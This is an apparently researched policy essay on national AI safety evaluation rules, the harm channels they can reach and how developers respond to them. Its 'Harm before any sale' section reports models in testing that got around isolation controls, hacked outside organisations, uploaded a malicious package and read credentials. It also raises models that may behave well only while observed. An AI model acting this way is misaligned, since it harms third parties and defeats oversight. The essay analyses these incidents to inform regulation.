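# National AI safety evaluation rules in a global market: whether one country's rule can work alone, and how it could spread

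## The argument for international adoption, and the background it needs

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would endanger people, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a power company's computers, and whether it tends to behave dangerously on its own. Since 2023, researchers, charities and some legislators have proposed making such tests a condition of sale for frontier models, the general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. An evaluation rule is a law that requires someone to test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before or while a developer offers it in a country. The country or bloc that passes the law is the regulated market.

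A few companies make frontier models and sell them across most of the world. Anyone who proposes a national rule therefore has to explain what one country's test can achieve if other countries have none.

### What an evaluation rule requires

Whoever drafts the rule has to decide who tests, what they look for, when they test, and what happens after a bad result.

The developer can test its own model, or the law can call for independent evaluation, meaning testing by a body that the developer does not own, govern or reward for a favourable result. The case for independence is mostly about incentives. Convergence Analysis, a research group, found in a 2024 review of AI regulation that nearly all meaningful research on safety evaluations was done privately by the leading companies, which had clear conflicts of interest. The group also doubted that regulators had the money or expertise to do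 the work themselves.

Evaluators can measure what a model can do (its capabilities) or what it would do if left to choose (its alignment). Convergence Analysis described an early capability test in which METR, a nonprofit that designs evaluations, examined whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. METR built four agents, three on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave them twelve tasks. All four found a password stored in a file system. None managed to phish a university student, which required building a fake website and emailing the student a link; one agent based its emails on a different person with the same name. METR concluded that the agents were far from able to replicate on their own, but conceded that better supporting software or further training might change the result. Those models are long obsolete, but the caveat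 still matters because a result of this kind applies only to the model and tools tested, at the time of the test.

Testing a model only at the moment of sale would miss dangerous capabilities that people discover later. *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023), a submission to the Australian government from the nonprofit Gradient Institute, pointed out that people had found such capabilities after release, and that failing to detect one does not show that a model lacks it. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) included among its options internal and external testing both before and after release, possibly by independent experts.

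If a model does badly in testing, the law can block its sale, order changes, force its withdrawal, or only require the developer to publish the findings. Two rules with identical tests can therefore have very different consequences. There is also no agreed pass mark. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on catastrophic risks, told Australia's home affairs department that AI models have no standard set of evaluations or performance thresholds, and so no defined test for a government or third party to repeat. A legislature that wants the power to refuse a model has to set its own threshold, and other countries' legislatures may set different ones.

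Voluntary testing avoids that difficulty by leaving the decision with the developer. Much of it now happens at AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study how to test them, usually without power to regulate. Australia's assistant minister for the digital economy, Andrew Charlton, said in his 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum* that his country's institute had begun testing frontier models in its first month and worked with regulators "without being a regulator itself". Under voluntary testing, a developer can decline to hand over its next model, or release one that tested badly, without breaking any evaluation rule. Charlton also said that nobody lets aircraft fly without airworthiness certification, but his institute does not have the power to withhold a similar certificate from an AI model.

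### How models reach users, and from where

Most people use a frontier model through its developer's servers. They type into an app, or a business connects its software to the model over the internet, and the model stays on those servers. The developer can block customers by country, keep records of misuse, and replace the model for everyone overnight. A regulator who wants a model off the market can order the developer to withdraw it.

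The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model without the developer's servers. The developer cannot recall these copies. A country can forbid companies to distribute or sell such a model, but people abroad who already have the file can keep using it, and in practice so can many people at home.

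By either route, the model may arrive inside someone else's product. The Australian government noted in its interim response that local firms can build overseas models into Australian applications. The firm the regulator can most easily reach may then be a local business with little idea of how the model works.

Where developers are based matters as much as how they deliver their models. A host state is one where frontier developers have their headquarters, staff and computers. An importing state mostly uses frontier models from elsewhere. There are few host states. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, from late 2025, counted only seven countries with a model among the world's top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. The United States led, with China less than six months behind, and the two together held 86% of the world's data centre capacity.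 As of December 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

AI use is spread far more widely. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) drew on data from more than 100 countries and estimated that over 1.2 billion people had ever used AI tools. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reported that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026, and that the share passed 30% in 26 economies. The United States ranked only 21st, at 31.3%. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the share at 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 63.4% in Singapore, though neither country has a model in that top 200.

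Microsoft estimates these figures from its own usage data, adjusted for devices, internet access and population. It counts all generative AI products together, so the figures do not give the number of countries in which any one company sells. They do establish that a great many states depend on models whose makers they do not govern. The categories also overlap, since a country like France can have a model in the top 200 and still import American ones.

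A host state can send inspectors to a developer's offices while a model is still in training, but an importing state can usually bargain only with access to its customers.

### The argument in premises

The case for international adoption can now be put in four steps:

1. A few developers, with headquarters in a few states, sell the same models worldwide.
2. A rule tied to sale in one country binds only what developers offer in that country.
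3. Some of the harms that evaluators test for cross borders, so people in the regulated market can suffer from what somebody does with a model elsewhere.
4. The rule therefore prevents more harm if other states adopt it too.

The argument for international adoption rests mainly on the rule's limited legal reach and on harms that cross borders. If a terrorist abroad can use an untested model to start a pandemic, a rule on domestic sales leaves people at home exposed. This would be true even if hundreds of companies in fifty countries made frontier models.

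The concentration of developers is a less clear argument for international adoption, and it partly weakens the case. If a company sells one model everywhere and one country's testers find a flaw in it, the cheapest remedy may be to fix the model for all customers. People in countries without any rule would then benefit at no cost to them. The rule legally binds only local sales, but its practical effect depends on how the developer responds, which is an empirical question. However, a company with customers all over the world can afford to lose a small country, so that country's threat to close its market is weak. Concentration also makes separate national tests look wasteful, since many governments would pay to test the same few models. That is a reason for governments to share test results even where no harm crosses a border.

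The argument has two further limits. First, it applies only to some harms. If a chatbot talks a lonely user into suicide, the harm occurs where the user lives, and a national rule can address it on its own. Second, the effect of wider adoption depends on which states adopt the rule. A rule in a host state could stop a dangerous model before it reached any market, whereas a rule in one more small importing state might change very little.

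### Useless, weaker, or too early

People who object to a national rule because the market is global may mean that the rule is useless alone, that it is weaker alone, or that the country should wait for other countries to act. These claims need different support.

The argument above supports only the claim that a national rule is weaker alone. To show that the rule is useless, someone would have to show that it prevents almost no harm even inside the regulated market. That would mean showing that developers ignore it or work around it, and that the harms people care about all come from abroad. Preventing a single local harm is enough to refute the claim that the rule is useless, though it may not be enough to justify the rule's cost.

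The advice that a country should wait depends on a premise about what it would lose by going first. Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, supplied one in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024). It argued that Australia relies on importing the technology, that "idiosyncratic AI-specific rules" would probably harm its economy in the long run, and that it should generally be an "international regulation-taker" while taking an active part in forums that write common standards. For general-purpose models, it advised the government to wait and see how the technology develops, then address real risks as they emerge. Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort* reported that by 2025 the Commission wanted to pause work on mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses and keep AI-specific law as a last resort. The Commission estimated that AI could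 add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade.

The Commission conflated two arguments. The first is that a small importer should follow the rules of bigger markets. This is compatible with a strict evaluation rule if a larger market adopts it first, but it fails as general advice because some country has to set the rules that others follow. The second is that nobody should regulate speculative harms, which would apply to the United States as much as to Australia, regardless of market size. That is reasonable advice for harms that a government can observe and then correct. It looks much worse for an engineered pandemic, where the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

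The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* objected that a pause would signal that Australia was content to take its rules from others, and would repeat the mistake of treating social media as harmless until proven otherwise. The social media comparison has some force, but the argument for leadership is weaker because other countries may not follow.

### Australia in 2023

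Australia debated this early, as an importer of AI. In June 2023 its government opened a consultation on safe and responsible AI. The discussion paper, quoted in iTnews' *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation*, described Australia as "a relatively small, open economy" for which harmonisation mattered because it affected the country's ability to use AI systems "supplied on a global scale". The global market was therefore a reason to align with trading partners, which is a separate question from whether a local safety test would work.

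The Gradient Institute's submission that July had the premises closest to the argument's. McCalman and colleagues wanted frontier developers to have to demonstrate before release that their models posed no danger to public safety, as makers of drugs and genetically modified organisms already must. They held that an exclusively national approach "isn't sufficient" because harms such as cyberwarfare and pandemics can cross borders, but they did not argue from the global market. They wanted Australia to build standards and enforcement at home without waiting for a coordinated international system, and to design them to fit one. To help bring that system about, they suggested sponsoring a UN General Assembly resolution; their plan did not include the UK summit. They cited the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as proof that binding agreements can succeed.

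Three months later, days before the meeting at Bletchley Park, Caetano and Simpson-Young (2023) published *AI Safety Summit*, also for the Gradient Institute. They listed seven companies, all American, that had frontier models or were working towards them: Amazon, Anthropic, Alphabet, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They wanted the summit to produce a shared sense of urgency about an agreement that included both China and the United States, and then a working group to design an international body. That body would write minimum safety standards and certify that each country's regulation met them. They did not specifically request independent evaluation of models. They thought Australia's lack of a large commercial stake was an advantage because it let the country act as an honest broker. This is a more hopeful view of an importing state than the Productivity Commission's.

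In *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), the charity Good Ancestors, then named Good Ancestors Policy, asked the state of New South Wales to keep out new frontier models unless developers could show, through research into how their models work internally, that unpredictable behaviour was highly unlikely. The charity acknowledged large gaps in that research, so the condition might have amounted to a ban on new frontier models for some time. It accepted that dealing with the gravest risks would take more than one state "doing the right thing", but it expected the state's own actions to "shape the market and set norms", partly because developers can end up applying large customers' requirements to all their products.

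The charity mentioned the UK summit as a chance for Australia's federal government to change course and take frontier risks seriously, but not as a way to spread an evaluation rule. Its federal submission of the same year, which it summarised in Good Ancestors Policy's *Safe and Responsible AI*, called for Australia to lead and join international agreements and to set up a laboratory to assess models.

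None of these documents contains the whole argument. The Gradient Institute described the cross-border harms and, in October, suggested the summit as a route to international adoption. Good Ancestors proposed the condition on sale and gave a reason to impose it early. The government made the point about globally supplied systems and used it to argue for harmonisation.

The government signed the summit's declaration that November. In its interim response two months later, it said its international focus was the risks from frontier AI "that is not being developed in Australia", and reported broad agreement among submissions that companies' voluntary commitments were insufficient. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 is milder than either group wanted. According to the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, existing regulators keep responsibility for AI harms in their own fields under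 the plan, and the new AI Safety Institute tests models and advises those regulators.

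## Which harms a rule on one market can prevent

How much weaker a national evaluation rule is on its own depends on the channels through which AI harms reach people in the regulated market. Someone in the country may do harm with a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers. Someone abroad may cause damage across the border with a hosted model. Harm can also come from an open-weight model, wherever its user lives, or from a model not yet sold, while its developer trains, tests or uses it internally. An attack from abroad with a downloaded model would fit two of these channels, so anyone adding up the harms should count it once, under open-weight models.

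### Use of a hosted model inside the country

A condition on sale works best here. If evaluators find that a model gives usable help with making a pathogen, the regulator can refuse to allow its sale. The developer must then fix the model or switch off access for customers in that country.

The law can also require the developer to keep monitoring its customers after the sale. Anthropic studied 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Across these accounts, users had applied AI to all 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods. Anthropic banned these customers only after they had used the model maliciously. It was enforcing its own usage policy, so a law would add something only where a developer does less than this voluntarily.

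Even in this channel, the rule doesn't block all of the harm. Evaluators miss things, and users can disguise where they are or buy access from someone else. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that underground marketplaces sell jailbroken models, whose safeguards someone has already defeated. The rule also prevents only the kinds of harm that its tests cover. A test of bioweapons knowledge doesn't measure whether a chatbot will encourage a suicidal user, so a legislature that wants to protect people from both harms has to require a test for each.

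### Use abroad

Buyers abroad can still get a model that the regulator has rejected, and use it against people in the regulated market.

An attack on South Korean financial firms in the autumn of 2026 was probably of this kind. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) gave the financial regulator's count of the damage in the first half of October. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike had found the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker and after money. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-developed tool that finds weaknesses in computer systems and breaks in with little human help. ARTEX ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, from China's Zhipu AI, and the American model Grok 4.6.

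Nobody has confirmed where the attacker was. In one session, the attacker asked an AI tool to draft a CV for a security researcher in Guangdong, first giving a birth date that implied an age of 19 and then an age of 26. Police identified 28 internet addresses, most of which hid the attacker's tracks. Later in October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described spies who combined the same tool with DeepSeek and another commercial model to attack several high-value targets.

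An attacker abroad could have ignored a South Korean rule requiring a safety test before these models were sold there. Wider adoption of such a rule might not solve the problem either, because an attacker who has models from three companies in two countries can lose one and keep using the others.

However, a government can reduce this sort of harm without regulating the model. Park reported that Korean regulators had found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed. Requiring those firms to fix their systems would protect them whichever model attackers use, and would not need any other country's agreement. This weakens the cross-border argument for evaluation rules in the case of ordinary cybercrime.

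An engineered disease would be much harder to defend against at home. If somebody abroad made a contagious pathogen with a model's help, travellers could bring it in, and producing a vaccine takes far longer than patching software. This is still hypothetical, and the Korean attacks are not evidence of how likely it is. If the model failed a domestic safety test, that would help only if the developer then fixed the model for all its customers.

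### Open-weight models

A national rule can stop a cloud provider from offering an open-weight model, or a business from building it into a product, but it can do almost nothing to stop people from running a downloaded copy privately.

Criminals already use such models. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", programs such as ARTEX that let an AI model carry out an intrusion step by step. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who supply access to hosted models without permission.

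It is hard to estimate a share of risk from this evidence. The agency did not separate attacks that used open models from attacks through resellers, and a developer can at least try to shut the resellers out. It also said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. An evaluation rule might not even have caught the models involved. If a legislature sets its threshold at catastrophic abilities, a cheap model that is only good at finding known weaknesses could pass.

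Stronger open-weight models are close behind the best hosted ones. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and that within a day the model took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for frontend coding, a narrow skill. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gave a more worrying comparison in a November report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It reported that an American developer had found Zhipu's newest open-weight model could write complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release only five months earlier.

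If the comparison is right, keeping the American model off the market delayed public access to such abilities by about five months. Such a delay is useful because it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws, but refusing a sale is unlikely to keep an ability out of circulation for long. The committee also estimated that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Evaluators who test an open-weight model only as published will therefore underestimate what users can make it do.

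The committee focused mainly on legitimate businesses. Over seven months, the two committees took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the companies were using Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committee found that businesses across the American economy were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and close to frontier performance, and that much of the use was hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

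An evaluation rule is difficult to apply to adapted copies of a model. A regulator has to decide whether each copy needs a new test, and it may not know that the copy exists. Requiring businesses to declare which model is inside a product would partly help, but only if suppliers know which model it is.

A rule could also cause leakage, the movement of risky activity to places the rule does not reach. If an evaluation rule made hosted models more expensive, more restricted or slower to arrive, some users would switch to downloaded ones. The American companies had no federal evaluation rule to escape and were attracted by price and convenience, but their behaviour shows that switching is practical for large firms. It is presumably at least as easy for a criminal, who has no customers to reassure. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US congressional commission on China, found that most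 Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and that worldwide uptake was accelerating.

The committee chairs worried mainly about dependence on China, and one of their remedies is to build an American alternative. An American open-weight model might remove the worry about Beijing's influence, but nobody could recall that model either once it was released.

A host state can examine a model before anyone publishes the weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, judged that China was moving towards such a system. Developers would release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China for domestic use. Such a review could prevent nearly all of the harm from a particular model, depending on what the reviewers looked for, but they might not give harm to foreigners high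 priority.

### Harm before any sale

Before a developer offers a model for sale, it trains and tests the model and may use it for its own work. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers during this pre-sale period.

OpenAI (2026) reported that in July, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring.

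Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. In each case, Anthropic had given Claude a hacking exercise built by an outside partner and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

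What the models did next varied a good deal:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most people install software written in Python. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
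- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it concluded that its surroundings were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In a similar accident, a Meta AI model hacked another company during testing. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026) reported that this was the third such disclosure in recent weeks. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the accident to a testing partner's error, which had given the model internet access.

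A condition on sale would have come too late to protect the victims of any of these incidents, and it might never have applied to the internal research model. An importing state could still ask for evidence of secure testing before it lets a model in. That would give developers a reason to be careful, but it works only if they find out what went wrong, and Anthropic did not find the January incident until August.

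The incidents also show that evaluation carries its own risks. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out the most it can do. A rule that leads more organisations to run such tests creates more chances for an accident, unless it also sets standards for isolating the model. Government tests carry this risk too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that the UK AI Security Institute had reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet during the institute's own tests, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own four incidents, and a regulator could easily add that requirement to an evaluation rule.

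The same investigation suggests that evaluators may miss severe misbehaviour in any channel. Anthropic's audits before release had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe, because the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Anthropic knew to run such a test only after the accident, when it built a replica of the PyPI case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

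### Adding up the channels

A simple sum puts these channels together:

share of risk prevented = the sum over channels of (share of risk × share blocked)

Risk here means expected harm to people in the regulated market, calculated by multiplying how likely each harm is by how bad it would be. The share blocked is the fraction of a channel's harm that the rule prevents, after allowing for tests that miss a danger and users who get around a ban.

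The figures in the following example are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones.

| Channel | Share of risk | Blocked by a local rule | Risk prevented | Blocked if developers apply the fix worldwide | Risk prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model used in the country | 40% | 80% | 32% | 80% | 32% |
| Hosted model used abroad | 30% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 24% |
| Open-weight models | 20% | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
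| Harm before any sale | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 34% | | 58% |

With these numbers, a rule in one country removes about a third of the risk. If developers apply the fix for all their customers, the rule removes well over half, even when no other government acts.

The worldwide fix adds 24 percentage points to the total, more than any other reasonable change to the blocked shares. If the tests block only 40% of the harm at home instead of 80%, the total for a purely local rule falls by 16 points, to 18%. Blocking 80% of the harm from open-weight models would add 14 points, but an importing state has no obvious way to do that. If a quarter of the harm that the rule blocks at home leaks to downloaded models, the total falls from 34% to 26%.

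The division of risk between channels can matter even more, and people disagree about it because they worry about different harms. Someone concerned with chatbots that harm their own users might put 90% of the risk in domestic use of hosted models and 10% in open-weight models. With the same blocked shares as before, the local rule prevents 73% of that risk, and a worldwide fix adds nothing. Someone concerned with engineered pandemics might put 10% in domestic use, 50% in hosted use abroad, 30% in open-weight models and 10% before sale. The local rule then prevents only 11%, and a worldwide fix raises this to 51%. These two people could agree on how the law works and still disagree about whether one country should act alone.

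### What a partial rule is worth

Defenders of a national rule can reply that preventing a third of a risk, or even a tenth, is worthwhile. They can add that the calculation leaves out the information testing produces, which other people can use, and the practice it gives a regulator before it needs stronger powers.

The case for one country acting alone is strongest when the aim is to protect local users, at least from the harms that the tests cover, because that protection does not depend on what other countries do.

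There is good evidence that test results are useful too. On 1 December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explained that two models had just solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built, and that the NCSC advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet. Anyone in any country can follow that advice, so a test can help against attacks that a sale condition does not block. Test results can also help after an open-weight model has been released. Partly for this reason, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to publish risk assessments of Chinese models.

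But the British institute produced this result without an evaluation rule. The example supports government testing, but it supports making that testing compulsory only to the extent that, without a rule, developers would refuse access or a government could not publish what it learned.

A harder objection comes from people who think AI could cause human extinction and who want an international ban on superintelligent systems until somebody can show they are safe. They think much of the danger comes from a model escaping human control, possibly before its developer sells it. If they put 70% of the risk before sale and 10% in each of the other channels, the local rule in the invented example prevents 9% of the total, or 17% with a worldwide fix. Even those figures may be too high, because a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. It is hard to judge whether this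 is happening. In Mythos 5's records, for example, the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, but Anthropic's later experiments suggested that this belief did not fully explain its behaviour.

People who hold this view can still support a modest rule. Published test results might alarm governments enough to make them act, and a future ban would need officials who know which companies can build the most advanced systems. It is less certain that a weak law makes a stronger one more likely. Legislators may get used to regulating AI, or they may decide that they have already dealt with it. There are past examples of each outcome, and when a stronger law did follow, it is rarely clear whether the first law led to it or public opinion led to both laws.

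Campaigners lose little by spending time on a modest rule unless a stronger bill is competing for the same votes. In an importing country, a ban on frontier development is usually not a competing option, because the country has no frontier developers to stop. Its more realistic alternatives are to spend the money on securing its banks and hospitals, or to have its diplomats press the countries where those developers are based.

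## How a developer responds: comply everywhere, make a separate version, delay or leave

A national evaluation rule prevents much more harm if developers make the resulting fixes for all their customers, but an importing state cannot order them to do so. A developer can change its model everywhere, sell a changed version only in the regulated market, launch there late, or stay out. Companies have faced the same choice over cars, chemicals and privacy settings, and research on those cases gives a fair idea of when a rule in one market changes products in others.

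### From California to Brussels

In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described the California effect. California had a large market and preferred strict consumer and environmental rules. To sell there, companies had to meet its standards, and many then built everything to those standards. Markus Anderljung, who studies AI governance, gave the example of car emissions in Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Policy Debate* (2022). Once a carmaker has changed its factory to meet California's limits, running a second production line for the other states is complicated.

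Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, applied the idea to the European Union and called the result the Brussels effect. In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) argued that market size alone could not explain the effect, since the United States, China and Japan also had large markets. She identified five conditions: a large market, the capacity to regulate, a preference for strict rules, customers who cannot move away, and products that are costly to split between markets. Where all five hold, companies follow the strictest rule everywhere without a treaty. They may then lobby their own governments to impose it on local rivals, which is one reason legislatures copy foreign rules.

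By this account, the EU wanted common rules for its own market, and its influence abroad was largely a by-product. In an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that the EU was the only jurisdiction that met all the conditions. A country like Australia plainly does not meet them all, so it matters which ones an evaluation rule needs.

### The five conditions, applied to a safety test

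Access to the market has to be worth more to the developer than the cost of adjusting to the rule. Bradford gives the example of an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. It affected Korean and Japanese carmakers, who sold many cars in Europe, but hardly affected American ones, who sold almost none there. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, partly because that was its share of world output. The same method would give Australia less than 2%. But a safety test costs roughly the same however many customers a country has, so even a small market may be worth the cost of a test.

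The country also needs regulators with the expertise to enforce the rule and the power to exclude companies that break it. Expertise in evaluation is hard to recruit because developers pay very well for the same skills. The European Commission expected enforcement of the EU's draft AI Act to need between 1 and 25 extra staff in each member state, and Siegmann and Anderljung noted complaints that this was far too few. Weak testers let dangerous models through, while slow testing delays safe models and gives developers a reason to go elsewhere.

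A rule can change products abroad only if it requires something that other markets do not. If a developer already runs the same tests voluntarily, the rule changes only who runs them and what happens after a bad result. When two countries measure the same thing, a developer can usually satisfy both by meeting the stricter limit. Conflict arises when a rule sets requirements that only a local product can satisfy. Anderljung warned in the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung debate that requiring developers to train models on European data would undermine any worldwide effect, because they would need a separate model for Europe.

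Bradford's fourth condition is that a rule must apply to what she calls inelastic targets. Consumers are one example, because a company can move its registered office to avoid a tax but cannot move Europe's consumers. An evaluation rule tied to sale meets this condition fairly well, but one tied to the place of training would not, because a developer can train in another country's data centre. AI customers are somewhat more mobile than buyers of toys or medicines, though, and if a rule is very burdensome, customers switching to open-weight models could shrink the market that gives the rule its force.

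Bradford considers the last condition, the difficulty of splitting the product, the most important in the theory. The obstacle may be legal. For example, two companies cannot complete a global merger in one country and remain separate in another. The obstacle may also be technical, or making one product may be cheaper. Some companies could split their products but choose not to, because they don't want customers elsewhere to see that Europeans get better protection.

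The cost of making a separate version of an AI system depends on how early in development the two versions have to diverge, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early or late forking. If compliance requires different training data, the developer may have to train and maintain two models. If a filter or a setting is enough, it can keep one model and vary the software around it. Tesla similarly used a software update to cut back its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Europe after a 2018 change in the regulations, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Telling customers apart is also cheap, since a developer can check internet addresses or use national app stores.

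A company that already sells different versions in different countries has paid part of this cost. This is one reason Siegmann and Anderljung expected European rules to affect Chinese companies less. Most of the dominant ones hardly operated outside China, and those that did tended to have separate products already.

### The developer's comparison

Siegmann and Anderljung express the choice as an inequality. A company applies the rule worldwide if, outside the regulated market, it earns more by selling the compliant product than by selling a non-compliant one. A simpler version needs four quantities:

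- P is the developer's profit in the regulated market, before the costs below.
- F is the cost of the evaluation.
- S is the cost of a separate version, including duplicate engineering and the work of telling customers apart.
- G is the profit lost elsewhere by applying the rule worldwide, for example because some customers prefer an unrestricted rival.

Leaving the market yields 0, making a separate version yields P − F − S, and complying worldwide yields P − F − G. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. F is 5 and S is 30 throughout.

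| Market | P | G | Leave | Separate version | Comply worldwide | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 200 | 0 | 5 | −165 | Separate version |
| Small | 40 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 25 | Comply worldwide |
| Large | 2,000 | 200 | 0 | 1,965 | 1,795 | Separate version |
| Large | 2,000 | 10 | 0 | 1,965 | 1,985 | Comply worldwide |

The size of the market determines whether the developer stays, but not whether it complies worldwide, because P and F are the same in both of the options that involve staying. A developer that stays will comply worldwide if G is smaller than S. A small country can therefore change a model for everyone, provided that the change costs little elsewhere and the country is worth serving.

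A small country has to keep its evaluation cheap if it wants to keep its suppliers, because a much smaller evaluation cost would drive a developer out of a small market than out of a large one. With G at 200, the developer earns only 5 by staying in the small market when the evaluation costs 5, so it would leave if the cost rose to 11. It would stay in the large market until the evaluation cost almost 1,970.

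In practice, market size also affects G somewhat, because the larger the regulated market's share of world sales, the less profit there is to lose elsewhere. G also depends on competitors, because customers who dislike a change have nowhere better to go if every leading developer makes it. Siegmann and Anderljung point to the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech, which Google, Facebook and other large companies applied worldwide. They suggest that such coordination is easier when a market has few firms, as frontier AI does.

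G can even be negative. Customers in Australia and New Zealand treat the EU's CE mark, which shows that a product meets European safety rules, as a sign of quality. If businesses elsewhere trusted a model more because it had passed an independent test, the developer would want to sell the tested version everywhere, even if making a separate one cost nothing.

Delay is a fourth option. Suppose that by launching six months late, the developer gives up half a year's profit but has time to find a fix that costs it nothing elsewhere, so it needs no separate version. In the small market it earns 40 − 20 − 5 = 15 in the first year, which beats the 5 from a separate version when G is 200. In the large market it earns 995, far less than the 1,965 it could have earned by launching immediately. Delays should therefore be more common in small markets than in large ones, even among developers that don't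 intend to leave.

If a developer delays releasing a model in the regulated market, users there get its benefits later, but regulators can first see what goes wrong elsewhere.

### Why a result travels further than a remedy

A model's test result holds wherever people use the model. If evaluators in Canberra find that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it can do the same in Nairobi. But the developer might respond only in Australia, either by blocking the dangerous answers for Australian accounts or by withdrawing the model there while still selling it everywhere else.

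Siegmann and Anderljung expected that risks found through European rules might push companies to fix their products globally, especially if an American court could later conclude that the companies had known about the danger. Bradford describes a similar effect in competition law, where foreign governments and plaintiffs learn from European investigations about conduct they can then pursue themselves. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought that a company might, perversely, make its European product different on purpose, so that faults found there would not count as evidence about the product it sold elsewhere.

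To include this pressure in the comparison, let L be the expected cost, in lawsuits and lost customers, of selling the unfixed model elsewhere after a bad result becomes known. A separate version then yields P − F − S − L, and the developer prefers to fix the model worldwide if G is smaller than S + L. In the large market, where G is 200 and S is 30, L must exceed 170 for the developer to prefer the worldwide fix. If the result stays confidential, L may be close to zero. Publishing at least a summary therefore makes a national test more likely to change what the developer sells abroad.

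A drawback of publication is that a developer that expects to fail may never submit its model, because a failed result remains public and the developer would still face L if it then withdrew. Deciding not to submit would be much easier in a market worth 40 than in one worth 2,000.

Where a developer applies a fix also depends on what the testers found. Few customers pay for help with making pathogens, so a developer that refuses such requests everywhere loses little revenue, though it annoys biologists whose legitimate questions it blocks by mistake. The ability to find flaws in software, however, is valuable to programmers who want to repair those flaws as well as to attackers. Removing that ability everywhere would reduce sales around the world, so the developer has a strong reason to confine the restriction to the country that demanded it.

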